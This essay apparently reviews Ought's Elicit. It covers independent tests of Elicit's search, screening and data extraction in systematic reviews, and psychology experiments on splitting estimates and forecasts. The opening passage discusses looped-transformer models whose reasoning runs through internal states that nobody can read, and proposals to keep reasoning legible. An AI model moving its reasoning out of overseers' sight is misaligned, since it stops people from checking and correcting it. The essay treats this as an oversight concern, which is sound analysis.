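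The use of looped transformers could matter more, because they let a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Astra reportedly uses this design, which passes the model's internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* states that the causal path to the answer in such models runs through these internal states, not through any written explanation. Researchers can translate each state into text, and the paper treats the translation as a faithful snapshot of what the model represents at that point. But these snapshots don't explain how the model got from one state to the next.

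Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

Stuhlmüller and Byun recommended limiting how much computation happens where nobody can read it. Using separate contexts could still limit it in a looped model, because the calls would exchange only text, even if the computation within each call was opaque. But the calls would have to stay short, and developers increasingly let one model work alone for hours.

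## Evaluations of Elicit in literature reviews

Elicit still divides its work into steps that a user can inspect. In February 2025 the company launched a version for systematic reviews, which aim to find and summarise every study relevant to a question. Elicit said such reviews start with up to 20,000 papers and narrow them to between 30 and 100, from which teams of three to five people extract data. Researchers can test Elicit on this work by repeating a finished review with it and comparing the results with what people found.

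### From a question to a report

The user enters a research question of two or three sentences and can add details, such as which patients or types of study to consider. The table below follows Elicit's help page as of September 2026.

| Stage | What the software does | What the user can inspect or change |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering papers | Finds up to 1,000 papers at first, from an index of 138 million papers, PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov | Add or delete searches, search by meaning or by exact keywords, upload papers |
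| Screening | Drafts criteria and excludes any paper that fails one of them | Edit the criteria, read the quotation behind each decision, move the threshold, overrule a decision |
| Extracting data | Answers a set of questions about each paper, in a table | Try the questions on a few papers and rewrite them, click on an answer to see the supporting quotations |
| Writing the report | Summarises the papers with the highest screening scores | Choose a template, raise the number of papers on costlier plans |

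By default the report covers at most 80 papers. The Pro plan allows up to 135 and the most expensive plans up to 200. If a review accepts more papers than the limit, the software picks among them by screening score, so it could leave out a large, careful trial in favor of a smaller one that fits the criteria more closely.

Several of these features are newer than most of the evaluations. Elicit (2025) announced in December that users could screen the full text of papers and extract data from their figures. More recently, Elicit let users export search strategies and the flow diagram required by PRISMA, the standard rules for reporting systematic reviews. The company recommends keyword searches for reviews that must follow those rules, because others can repeat a keyword search exactly.

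### What the search misses

For *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025), Lau and Golder used the review mode of Elicit Pro to repeat four recent reviews in February and March 2025. Golder had worked on two of the original reviews. For each review, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant and screened them against criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review.

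One of the four was a review of earlier reviews on how vaping harms young people, and it had included 56 papers. Elicit selected 38, of which 14 were among the 56. Two more of the 38 met the criteria, but the original search had missed them. Elicit therefore found 16 of the 58 known relevant papers, a recall (which these studies call sensitivity) of 27.6%. Its precision was 42.1%, since 16 of the 38 papers it selected were relevant.

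The table gives both measures for all four reviews. Elicit's precision before screening is calculated from the published counts, with all 500 papers treated as selected.

| Review | Relevant papers Elicit kept | Elicit's sensitivity | Original search's sensitivity | Elicit's precision after screening | Elicit's precision before screening | Original search's precision before screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
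| Vaping | 16 of 58 | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| Physical activity | 13 of 51 | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 36 of 52 | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 16 of 45 | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

Lau and Golder compared Elicit's precision after it had screened its results with the precision of the original database searches before any screening. On that basis, they called Elicit's average of 41.8% "impressively high" next to the database searches' 7.55%. Before screening, Elicit's average precision was about 5.8%, slightly worse than that of the database searches. Screening cut each set of 500 papers to about 48, which saved a lot of reading, but it also removed a third of the relevant papers that Elicit's search had found.

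Elicit's searches found 104 of the 195 papers in the original reviews, and its screening rejected 34 of those. The searches missed the other 91, although 76 of them were in Semantic Scholar, the academic index Elicit searched. Ranking therefore accounted for more of the missed papers than gaps in the index did.

Some of Elicit's screening decisions were also plainly wrong or inconsistent. In the physical activity review, it accepted nine papers from before 2015 despite a criterion that excluded them. It also scored two copies of the same paper differently, accepting one and rejecting the other.

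The original searches' sensitivity is somewhat overstated, because those searches supplied most of the list of relevant papers, and a paper that both methods missed doesn't lower the measured sensitivity of either. Elicit found 11 relevant papers that the original searches had missed, several of which weren't in the main medical databases. Lau and Golder reasonably concluded that Elicit was useful as an addition to a traditional search but couldn't replace one. They wanted a replacement to have a sensitivity of at least 90%.

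Elicit did worse in an older test, which used searches from April 2023. *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review* (Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with one finished review. According to Lau and Golder, Elicit found three of the review's 17 studies (17.6%) and three relevant ones that the review had missed. A summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, implies that the review had 20 studies, which would lower the figure to 15%. The summary also reports that three identical searches returned 246, 169 and 172 papers. Scored in the same way, Elicit found between 24% and 67% of the studies in the four reviews of 2025. The software may have improved, but the topics also differed, and topic alone made a large difference among those four.

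### Searching through other people's reviews

The phrasing of a query also matters. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies*, Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026) tested the free version of Elicit and two rivals, SciSpace and Scite, in November 2024. They compared the first 50 results for each query with the 32 trials included in their own review of mometasone, a treatment for allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar allergies).

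When the researchers asked for trials, Elicit and SciSpace each found 11 of the 32 trials, and Scite found one. They then asked for earlier systematic reviews and collected every reference in the relevant ones. This raised Elicit's total to 18 and SciSpace's to 13, while Scite's stayed at one. The three platforms together found no more trials than Elicit alone. Much of Elicit's improvement therefore came from lists that human reviewers had already compiled, which wouldn't exist for a new question.

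Nine of the 14 trials that Elicit missed had never appeared in a journal and had results only in a trial registry. Elicit now searches ClinicalTrials.gov, which may help it find such trials.

Missing half the trials may not change a review's conclusion. For seasonal allergies, the full review found that mometasone lowered a nasal symptom score by 0.95 points, based on 17 studies. The eight studies that the AI platforms found gave an estimate of 0.98 points. But for year-round allergies, the platforms found only one of three studies, and the estimated benefit rose from 1.70 to 2.40 points. Low sensitivity matters less when there are many trials and the missing ones resemble the rest.

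Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues also found every trial in two smaller reviews of allergy drugs. But in October 2025, another team using the same method found only 17 of 48 studies for a review of whether diabetes raises the risk of tuberculosis. These were observational studies, in which researchers don't assign a treatment, and their titles and abstracts often don't state the design clearly. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Elicit found only 26 of 106 studies across four reviews on glaucoma, ranging from 2 of 32 in one review to 15 of 30 in another.

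### Why Elicit's own figures are higher

In March 2025 Elicit reported that its screening kept 93.6% of the relevant papers from 58 published reviews. This is higher than Lau and Golder's average sensitivity of 39.5%, mostly because the company tested only the screening. It assumed that researchers would bring their own collection of papers and use Elicit's search to add to it.

That doesn't explain all of the difference, because in the independent test the screening kept only 70 (67%) of the 104 relevant papers that reached it. The company attributed half of its own wrong exclusions to badly drafted criteria, which a careful user would correct, but Lau and Golder had already corrected theirs by hand.

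A stricter setting is a more likely explanation. In the company's test, the screening rejected 62.8% of irrelevant papers (its specificity) and accepted the other 37.2%. In the four independent reviews, it accepted fewer than 10% of all papers. A looser setting catches more relevant papers but leaves people with more to read. If a search returned 5,000 papers, 50 of them relevant, screening at the company's rates would accept 47 of the relevant papers and about 1,840 irrelevant ones.

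The company's test may also have been easier than a real review. A language model picked out the relevant papers from each published review. The irrelevant ones came from Consensus, another academic search engine, and the company removed any that a language model judged too relevant. Removing them reduced the risk of labelling a relevant paper as irrelevant, but it probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

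Cao and colleagues, who developed the rival system otto-SR, report much better results. Their paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), gives a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9% in screening. At that specificity, only about 100 irrelevant papers would remain from the same 5,000. These too are a developer's own figures, and the two companies tested their systems on different papers, so otto-SR's better results may partly reflect easier material.

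Human reviewers also miss relevant studies. In the otto-SR test, the usual procedure with two human reviewers had a sensitivity of 81.7%. The *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), from Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for reviews, cites an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. It suggests that AI could reduce this risk as a second reviewer. Elicit would be a good candidate for this role if it kept 93.6% of relevant papers in practice, but a much weaker one if it kept 67%.

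### How accurately it reads the papers

After choosing the papers for a review, researchers record facts from each one, such as the number of participants and the size of the effect. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested Elicit on this task with 30 articles in July 2024, comparing its 90 answers with data that two people had extracted independently. Elicit scored 92% and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, about 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

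A few weeks later, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues asked Elicit seven questions about each of 20 randomised trials (*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, 2025). They compared its answers with summaries that one trained reviewer had written and another had checked. Elicit's answers contained at least as much information as the summaries in only half of the cases.

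The two studies' results are closer than they look because the studies scored incomplete answers differently. Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if it lacked one piece of data. Bianchi and colleagues had a separate category for answers that were accurate but lacked something important, and 45.7% of Elicit's answers fell into it. Answers with wrong information made up 4 of 90 in the first study and 6 of 140 in the second, about 4% in each. In three of the four wrong answers in the first study, Elicit gave numbers that appeared nowhere in the article.

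When asked about the effects of a treatment, which are usually what readers most want to know, Elicit left out important information for 19 of the 20 trials.

Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, with seven reviews from the life and environmental sciences. Elicit gave them free accounts but had no part in designing the study. For each review, they used eight papers to develop their questions and another eight to test them. They tried 90 questions and rewrote each up to five times, until Elicit answered it correctly for at least seven of the eight papers. Twenty questions never met this standard. The researchers tested the other 70 on the second set of papers, and only 48 met it again.

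Elicit's accuracy in the test was 86.6%. This overstates how well it would do on any question a reviewer might ask, since the researchers had already dropped the questions it handled worst. On a subset that two people had also answered, Elicit disagreed with the reference on 10.6% of the answers, while the two people disagreed with each other on 1.9%. It made some odd mistakes, such as often taking a mention of ethics approval as evidence that a study's researchers had registered their plan in advance, and missing funding statements that people find easily. It also helped uncover eight errors in the human data.

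In May 2025, before Lagisz and colleagues analysed their results, Elicit moved all its users to a "high accuracy" mode. When the researchers repeated the test, accuracy fell to 82.1%. Sixty answers changed from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. They reported a p-value of 0.053, but they used a statistical test for unrelated samples, and pairing the answers from the two rounds makes chance a less likely explanation. The new version may not have been worse in general, because the researchers had tuned their questions to the old one. Questions that a team has refined over several weeks could work less well after an update.

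Users also can't choose the underlying model or keep it constant. Lau and Golder described Elicit as running on GPT-3, which was probably out of date by then. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, which used Elicit later in 2025, named the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families and said that Elicit selected the model for each task.

### The quotations and the 10% figure

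Users of Elicit are meant to check an answer by reading the quotations next to it. Lagisz and colleagues asked the same questions about the same papers from different accounts. Of 536 answers, 476 were identical, but the quotations matched in only 200 cases and the written reasoning in 158. Different sentences can support the same fact, so these differences aren't necessarily a fault, but they do suggest that the reasoning is better treated as an aid to checking than as a record of how Elicit reached the answer.

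In 2022, when Elicit usually answered from one selected paragraph, Stuhlmüller said that misrepresentations were down to about 10%, which he called unacceptable. The 4% in the two studies from 2024 is lower but not directly comparable, because those studies mostly asked about standard features of medical papers. Nobody seems to have repeated his measurement. Lagisz and colleagues' error rates of 13% to 18% aren't comparable either, since they also include missing answers.

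Elicit reports that its software extracts data with 94% accuracy. It used a language model to judge whether the software's answers matched 128 carefully checked ones. In an earlier test, such automatic judgements agreed with people's 89% of the time, so they can't reliably distinguish 94% from a slightly lower score.

| Test | Date of the extractions | Material | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
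| Helms Andersen and colleagues | July 2024 | 30 articles | Two people working independently | 92% correct, 89% if answers must be complete |
| Bianchi and colleagues | August and September 2024 | 20 trials | One reviewer, checked by another | 50% at least as full as the reference, 4% wrong |
| Lagisz and colleagues | Before and after the May 2025 update | 56 papers | Published data that two people had extracted or checked | 86.6%, then 82.1% |
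| Elicit | About March 2025 | 128 answers | Checked answers, compared by a language model | 94% |

Other results fall well outside this range. The glaucoma study counted 655 of Elicit's 1,274 answers as accurate, or 51%. Elicit reports that the German consulting firm VDI/VDE expanded a review of educational programmes from 50 to 550 papers and found Elicit's answers 99.4% accurate. Such differences depend partly on what people count. In the ketogenic diet review, Elicit and human reviewers disagreed in three of 15 studies (20%), but on only about 0.9% of the individual entries.

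Comparisons with general-purpose models are also mixed. The company cites a 2024 preprint in which researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, rated Elicit's answers about fisheries papers above those from their own GPT-4 Turbo programs. Helms Andersen and colleagues found no clear advantage over ChatGPT. Both comparisons used models that their developers have since replaced several times.

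### Values and forecasts

Each of these tests relied on an existing answer, either a list of relevant papers or a fact printed in one of them. In *Elicit*, a librarian's review of the product, Janice Kung (2023) described it as ideal for questions like "Does x affect y?", for which there are trials to find. Even within literature reviews, Elicit did worse when a task required more interpretation. Helms Andersen and colleagues got complete answers about study design for all 30 articles, but about the main outcome for only 22. The search did best on a fertility drug review, which had well-defined treatments and outcomes, and worst on the two public health topics.

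Writing the report requires the most judgement, and the independent studies cover it least. The company has said that specialists rated its reports as more accurate than competitors'. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Adults with Type 2 Diabetes* used Elicit to find and screen papers and extract data, but deliberately left out its automated report, and the researchers wrote the interpretation themselves.

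Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues note that a medical guideline has to consider patients' values, cost and fairness as well as the evidence, and that nobody has evaluated AI searches for those purposes. Suppose Elicit correctly reports that mometasone lowers a symptom score by about one point. Whether that justifies using a spray every day depends on how much the symptoms bother someone and what else they could do with the money. Two people can agree on every figure and still decide differently, so there is no reference answer for measuring accuracy.

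The literature doesn't yet contain the answer to a forecasting question, which only becomes known later. A review can collect the known harms of vaping, but predicting how many vapers will have lung disease in 2055 also requires assumptions about future products, laws and habits, and a judgment about how much weight each study deserves for people who don't resemble its participants. A tool that finds more of the studies would give a forecaster better material to start from. The evaluations measured how many of the studies Elicit found and how accurately it copied facts from them, but not whether anyone used it to make a better forecast or decision.

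## Experiments on people's judgement with and without AI help

Decades before Ought existed, psychologists tested whether splitting a question helps people answer it. In some experiments one person worked through all the parts, and in others each person judged a single part, much like a worker in one of Ought's trees.

### Estimating a number from its parts

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) uses the sales of a new magazine about raising exotic animals to show that people know more than they think. Most people would probably say they have no idea how many copies it would sell, but they would also say the number is above 1,000 and below 100 million. Splitting an estimate into parts is meant to help them use that knowledge.

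One question in their experiment was how many pairs of men's trousers American firms made in a year. The answer was 124 million. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate has a ratio of 1.

If someone guesses five million, the error ratio is 24.8. If they instead estimate that 90 million men each buy two pairs a year, the answer is 180 million and the error ratio is about 1.5. This split ignores imported trousers, just as Anna's split of the bathtub question ignored the gaps between coins, but the answer is still much closer than the guess.

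When people multiply the parts, they also multiply the errors. If both numbers are 20% too high, the result is 44% too high. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the result is only 4% too low. More generally, suppose each of *k* parts is typically wrong by a factor of *f*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go the same way. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of about

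*f*^√(*k*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

If an estimate is the product of five parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, it will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 when the parts' errors are unrelated and 2.5 when they are perfectly correlated. Splitting helps only if this combined error is smaller than the error of a direct guess. If direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of ten, splitting into two parts with unrelated errors helps only when each part is wrong by a factor of less than about five.

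Correlated errors are probably a bigger problem for a tree of language models than for a group of people. If every worker is a copy of the same model, which tends to overestimate how much people buy, the mistake can appear in several parts of the tree at once.

### What happened with ten estimates

MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help with numbers that are both very large and unfamiliar, because people find such numbers hard to picture. For example, a paper Armstrong co-wrote in 1975 gave the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. He and his co-authors missed the mistake in proofreading, and other papers repeated the wrong number.

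The researchers randomly assigned 280 participants to guess each number directly or estimate its parts. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios for each method, and the last column divides one mean by the other.

| Question | True value | Direct guess | From parts | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times better |
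| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times worse |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times worse |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times worse |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 times better |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times worse |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times better |
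| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 times better |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times better |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times better |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers and made them worse for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong described the gain on large numbers as roughly 20-fold. They got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other and taking the median of the six differences. Dividing the ratios makes more sense for a claim about how many times better the estimates were, and it gives a median of only about four.

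The evidence that splitting harms estimates of small numbers is also weaker than it looks. MacGregor and Armstrong put the harm at 458%, but they again got this figure by subtracting. Dividing gives a median loss of a factor of about 1.5. The only statistically significant loss was on Argentine immigrants, and splitting significantly improved the estimates for the coin. In their reanalysis of an older experiment, splitting raised the typical error only from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller, more familiar numbers, and cut it from 99.3 to 3.0 for six large, unfamiliar ones.

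Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants into parts worked badly because no part was easier to answer than the whole question. The median participant was wrong by a factor of almost two on one part, the population of the United States. The middle half of the estimates covered a nearly 140-fold range after splitting, compared with a tenfold range for direct guesses.

Anyone with an almanac could have looked up the population. This is a point in favour of Ought's approach, because one sub-question in a tree can go to a search engine while people estimate the rest. It also suggests that the creatine recipe, which had no search, lacked one of the main benefits of splitting a question.

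### Deciding whether to split

MacGregor later reviewed this research in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*. He advised people to split an estimate only if they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. In the 1994 paper, he and Armstrong had suggested a way to decide whether to split. When people are unsure about a number, twenty of them first guess it directly. If the highest quarter of their guesses average seven digits or more, splitting is worth considering. The next step is to compare how much people disagree about the whole, each part and the recombined answer. If they agree most when they guess directly, they should keep using direct guesses.

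Ought's bathtub question wouldn't pass the first check, because the number of dimes has only six digits. But the seven-digit limit is arbitrary, as MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledged, and changing the units can put a number on the other side of it. Comparing disagreement is more useful, and a language-model program could do it with little effort by asking the whole question and each sub-question many times. The comparison would still miss errors that every copy of the model shares.

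*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also recommends splitting the same question in several ways and reconciling the results into one estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which people with two estimates from different methods tended to settle on a value between them. That is reasonable if both methods are roughly sound, but in the bathtub example an average would keep half of the error from the gaps between coins.

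Participants who split the questions were less confident than those who guessed directly. On average, those who split expected 32.6% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, but only 9.0% were. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9%, and 10.9% were. Splitting often made very bad estimates less bad, but it didn't produce more answers that were nearly right.

### Probabilities that add up to 164%

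Splitting a question affects probability judgements, such as forecasts, differently from other judgements. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach a probability to a description of an event, not to the event itself. Listing the specific ways something could happen, which they called unpacking, makes it seem more likely. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

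Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average probability | After scaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% | 8.5% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% | 15.9% |
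| He lives for between one and ten years | 55% | 33.5% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% | 42.1% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The first three outcomes together mean that the man dies within ten years, and their probabilities sum to 95%. The physicians who gave him a 69% chance of living longer than that implied a 31% chance that he would die within ten years.

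Each physician judged one branch without seeing the others' estimates, as workers do in Ought's trees. A worker who asked for only the first three probabilities and added them would conclude that the man was almost certain to die within ten years, and wouldn't see the fourth answer, which contradicts this.

The last column of the table shows an obvious fix, dividing every probability by 1.64. The probabilities then add up to 100%, but they may still be wrong. If somebody had split the third outcome into "one to five years" and "five to ten years", the two parts would probably have received more than 55% between them. Scaling would then have lowered the probabilities of the other outcomes, so the forecast would depend partly on how somebody divided the outcomes.

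The problem mostly disappears when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half estimated his chance of surviving his hospital stay and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. A tree of yes-or-no questions should therefore be safer than giving each worker a different item from a long list.

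### Longer lists and different decisions

In another experiment, 59 doctors at Stanford considered the case of a young actress with pain in her lower abdomen. Half divided 100% among two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The others saw three more named diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis, which both groups saw, averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

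Lists can also affect what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also listed more serious possibilities, 32% did. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

These results show that people are inconsistent, but they mostly don't show which version leads to better answers, because the patients were invented. The heart-attack case is a partial exception, since there were published statistics for similar patients and every group's estimate was too high. Redelmeier and colleagues still advised doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. That seems sensible, since a longer list can remind doctors of possibilities they had forgotten, and keeping the level of detail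 similar should limit the distortion.

A tree of sub-questions can push an answer up or down even when no one has made a factual mistake. Listing alternative ways for something to happen tends to raise its estimated probability, while listing steps that all have to hold can lower it, as happened to the correct argument about cookies in Ought's tutorial.

### Branches nobody draws

A tree can also leave something out. Engineers use fault trees, which sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, to assess risks such as a leak of radioactive waste. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. The figures below come from the researchers' later summary in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

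Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures had each cause. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a category for all other problems. Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to the "other" category. Other students saw a tree with three of the branches missing. They should have assigned to "other" that 7.8% plus everything the first group assigned to the missing branches.

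| Participants | Branches they saw | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Battery, fuel, engine | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students mostly spread the missing share over the branches they could see. In the first group, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

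The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues called them almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave "other" 6.0%. The shortened tree should have raised that figure by about 38 points but raised it by 15.5, or 41% of the correct amount, compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. The mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing, though both groups of mechanics were small.

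*Fault Trees* also reports that a cause seemed more important when the diagram showed it as two branches, which supports the worry about scaling the physicians' estimates. But adding more detail to the tree had only small effects, so not every kind of unpacking makes a large difference.

Ought's trees seem especially prone to missing branches, such as the gaps between coins in the bathtub example. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment had similar trouble noticing missing evidence. One precaution would be to have a second worker split the question without seeing the first split, then compare the two. This takes more work, and it helps only if the workers don't overlook the same things.

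Even when a list is complete, people can miss a connection between its branches. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core because the builders hadn't kept the electrical cables apart. Five workers who each checked one cooling system might have found nothing wrong, so someone also had to check what all five had in common.

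### How sure is 99% sure?

Large trees also need workers who know when they are likely to be right. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, meaning they were about 99% sure, they were right 73% of the time. Participants in a second experiment, who first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, did somewhat better, but they were still right only 83% of the time when they gave odds of at least 50 to 1.

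If each of 30 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being right. At 73% per step, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Real steps may be more reliable than that, because the 73% figure comes from questions about causes of death, a topic on which news coverage misleads people. Participants overestimated how common homicide was, for example, because newspapers report so many murders. On general-knowledge questions, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 80% of the time, which is still much too low for a long argument.

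### Forecasting with Elicit in 2020

These experiments are directly relevant to Ought's first version of Elicit, which helped people break down forecasts. In October 2020, Ought argued that making a decision often amounts to making two forecasts. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising needs to predict its revenue with and without the adverts.

Ought expected Elicit to be most useful for forecasts that rely more on someone's understanding of the world than on data. Ought gave the example of Alex Beal's forecast of whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 ruling on abortion rights, if President Trump nominated a new justice. Beal split the question into parts and estimated their probabilities from his beliefs about Trump and the court.

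In Elicit, forecasters could divide a prediction into ranges, give each a probability and a note, and save every version. Once the outcome was known, they could look back and see whether they had overlooked a factor or given one too much weight. They could enter overlapping ranges and probabilities that didn't add up. Elicit then plotted the distribution and showed other beliefs that the numbers implied, so that forecasters could correct themselves.

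Such a display might have helped a physician who estimated all four outcomes for the heart-attack patient. It wouldn't have helped physicians who each estimated one, because none of them had contradicted themselves. To find an inconsistency between their estimates, a person or part of the program has to compare all of them.

Users still had to come up with the parts. Ought hoped that language models would eventually suggest all the factors in a forecast for the user to accept or reject, find base rates (how often similar things have happened before), and turn a phrase like "most likely above 50" into a probability distribution. That December, in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, Ought invited forecasters to try the first such features. A user gave GPT-3 a few examples of a small task, and Elicit could then repeat the task across thousands of publications or datasets.

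A model's list of factors could remind forecasters of things they had forgotten, as the longer list may have done for the Stanford doctors. The model's list could also look so complete that forecasters stop thinking about what is missing, as happened with the shortened fault trees. Ought's announcements contain plans and demonstrations but no comparison of forecasts made with and without these features.

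### Trials of help with splitting

Nobody seems to have published a good trial of whether an AI system that splits open questions helps people answer them better. Two related studies from 2022 used models now long out of date. Xie and colleagues let people probe a model with sub-questions. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai studied people who worked with a chain of smaller model calls instead of a single prompt. Neither study tested splitting questions on long-range forecasts or policy decisions, the kind of question Ought most wanted to help with.

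Since 2024, researchers have also run randomised trials in which people forecast events or diagnose patients with the help of a general chatbot. These trials can show whether access to a model improves people's answers, but not whether splitting a question into small tasks does, because the chatbot may just give people information they didn't have.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare people working alone, people with an ordinary chatbot, and people with a program that uses the same model to split the question. Both kinds of AI help would have to use similar amounts of time and computation. They would also need the model's answers without a person involved. Suppose people score 60% alone and 70% with the program, while the model scores 80% by itself. The program has helped them, but they would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

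Forecasts of events a few months away would be a practical place to start, since researchers could score them fairly soon. A broad question, such as how to invest $100,000 to do the most good, is much harder to use in a trial because they would first need a way to tell which answers were better.

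## Trials and surveys of harm to people's own reasoning

AI help can also make people reason worse. Researchers have tested several ways this could happen, mostly with general chatbots or simulated AI advice. None of these experiments used a program that gives sub-questions to separate workers, so the results may not fully apply to Ought's methods.

### Accepting wrong answers

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's wrong output when one could have noticed the error. Ought hoped that visible reasoning would help people notice such errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people in the United States to answer difficult factual questions with help from Theta, an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's responses came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

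| What Theta provided | Right answers people accepted | Wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, which is probably why, in the first row, participants found the wrong answers more believable. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

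Whether explanations and sources help or harm people overall depends on how often the model is right. With Theta, explanations raised the share of correct final answers from 44.5% to 47.7%, and sources raised it to 52.6%. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have raised their scores from 63% to 72%, and sources to 69%. People who accepted every answer would have scored 90%. This is the best reply to worries about overreliance, since people can get more answers wrong by distrusting an accurate model than by trusting it. The reply is weaker for the questions Ought cared about, because nobody knows how accurate the model is on them.

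Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers with such explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the size of the contradictions' effect is uncertain.

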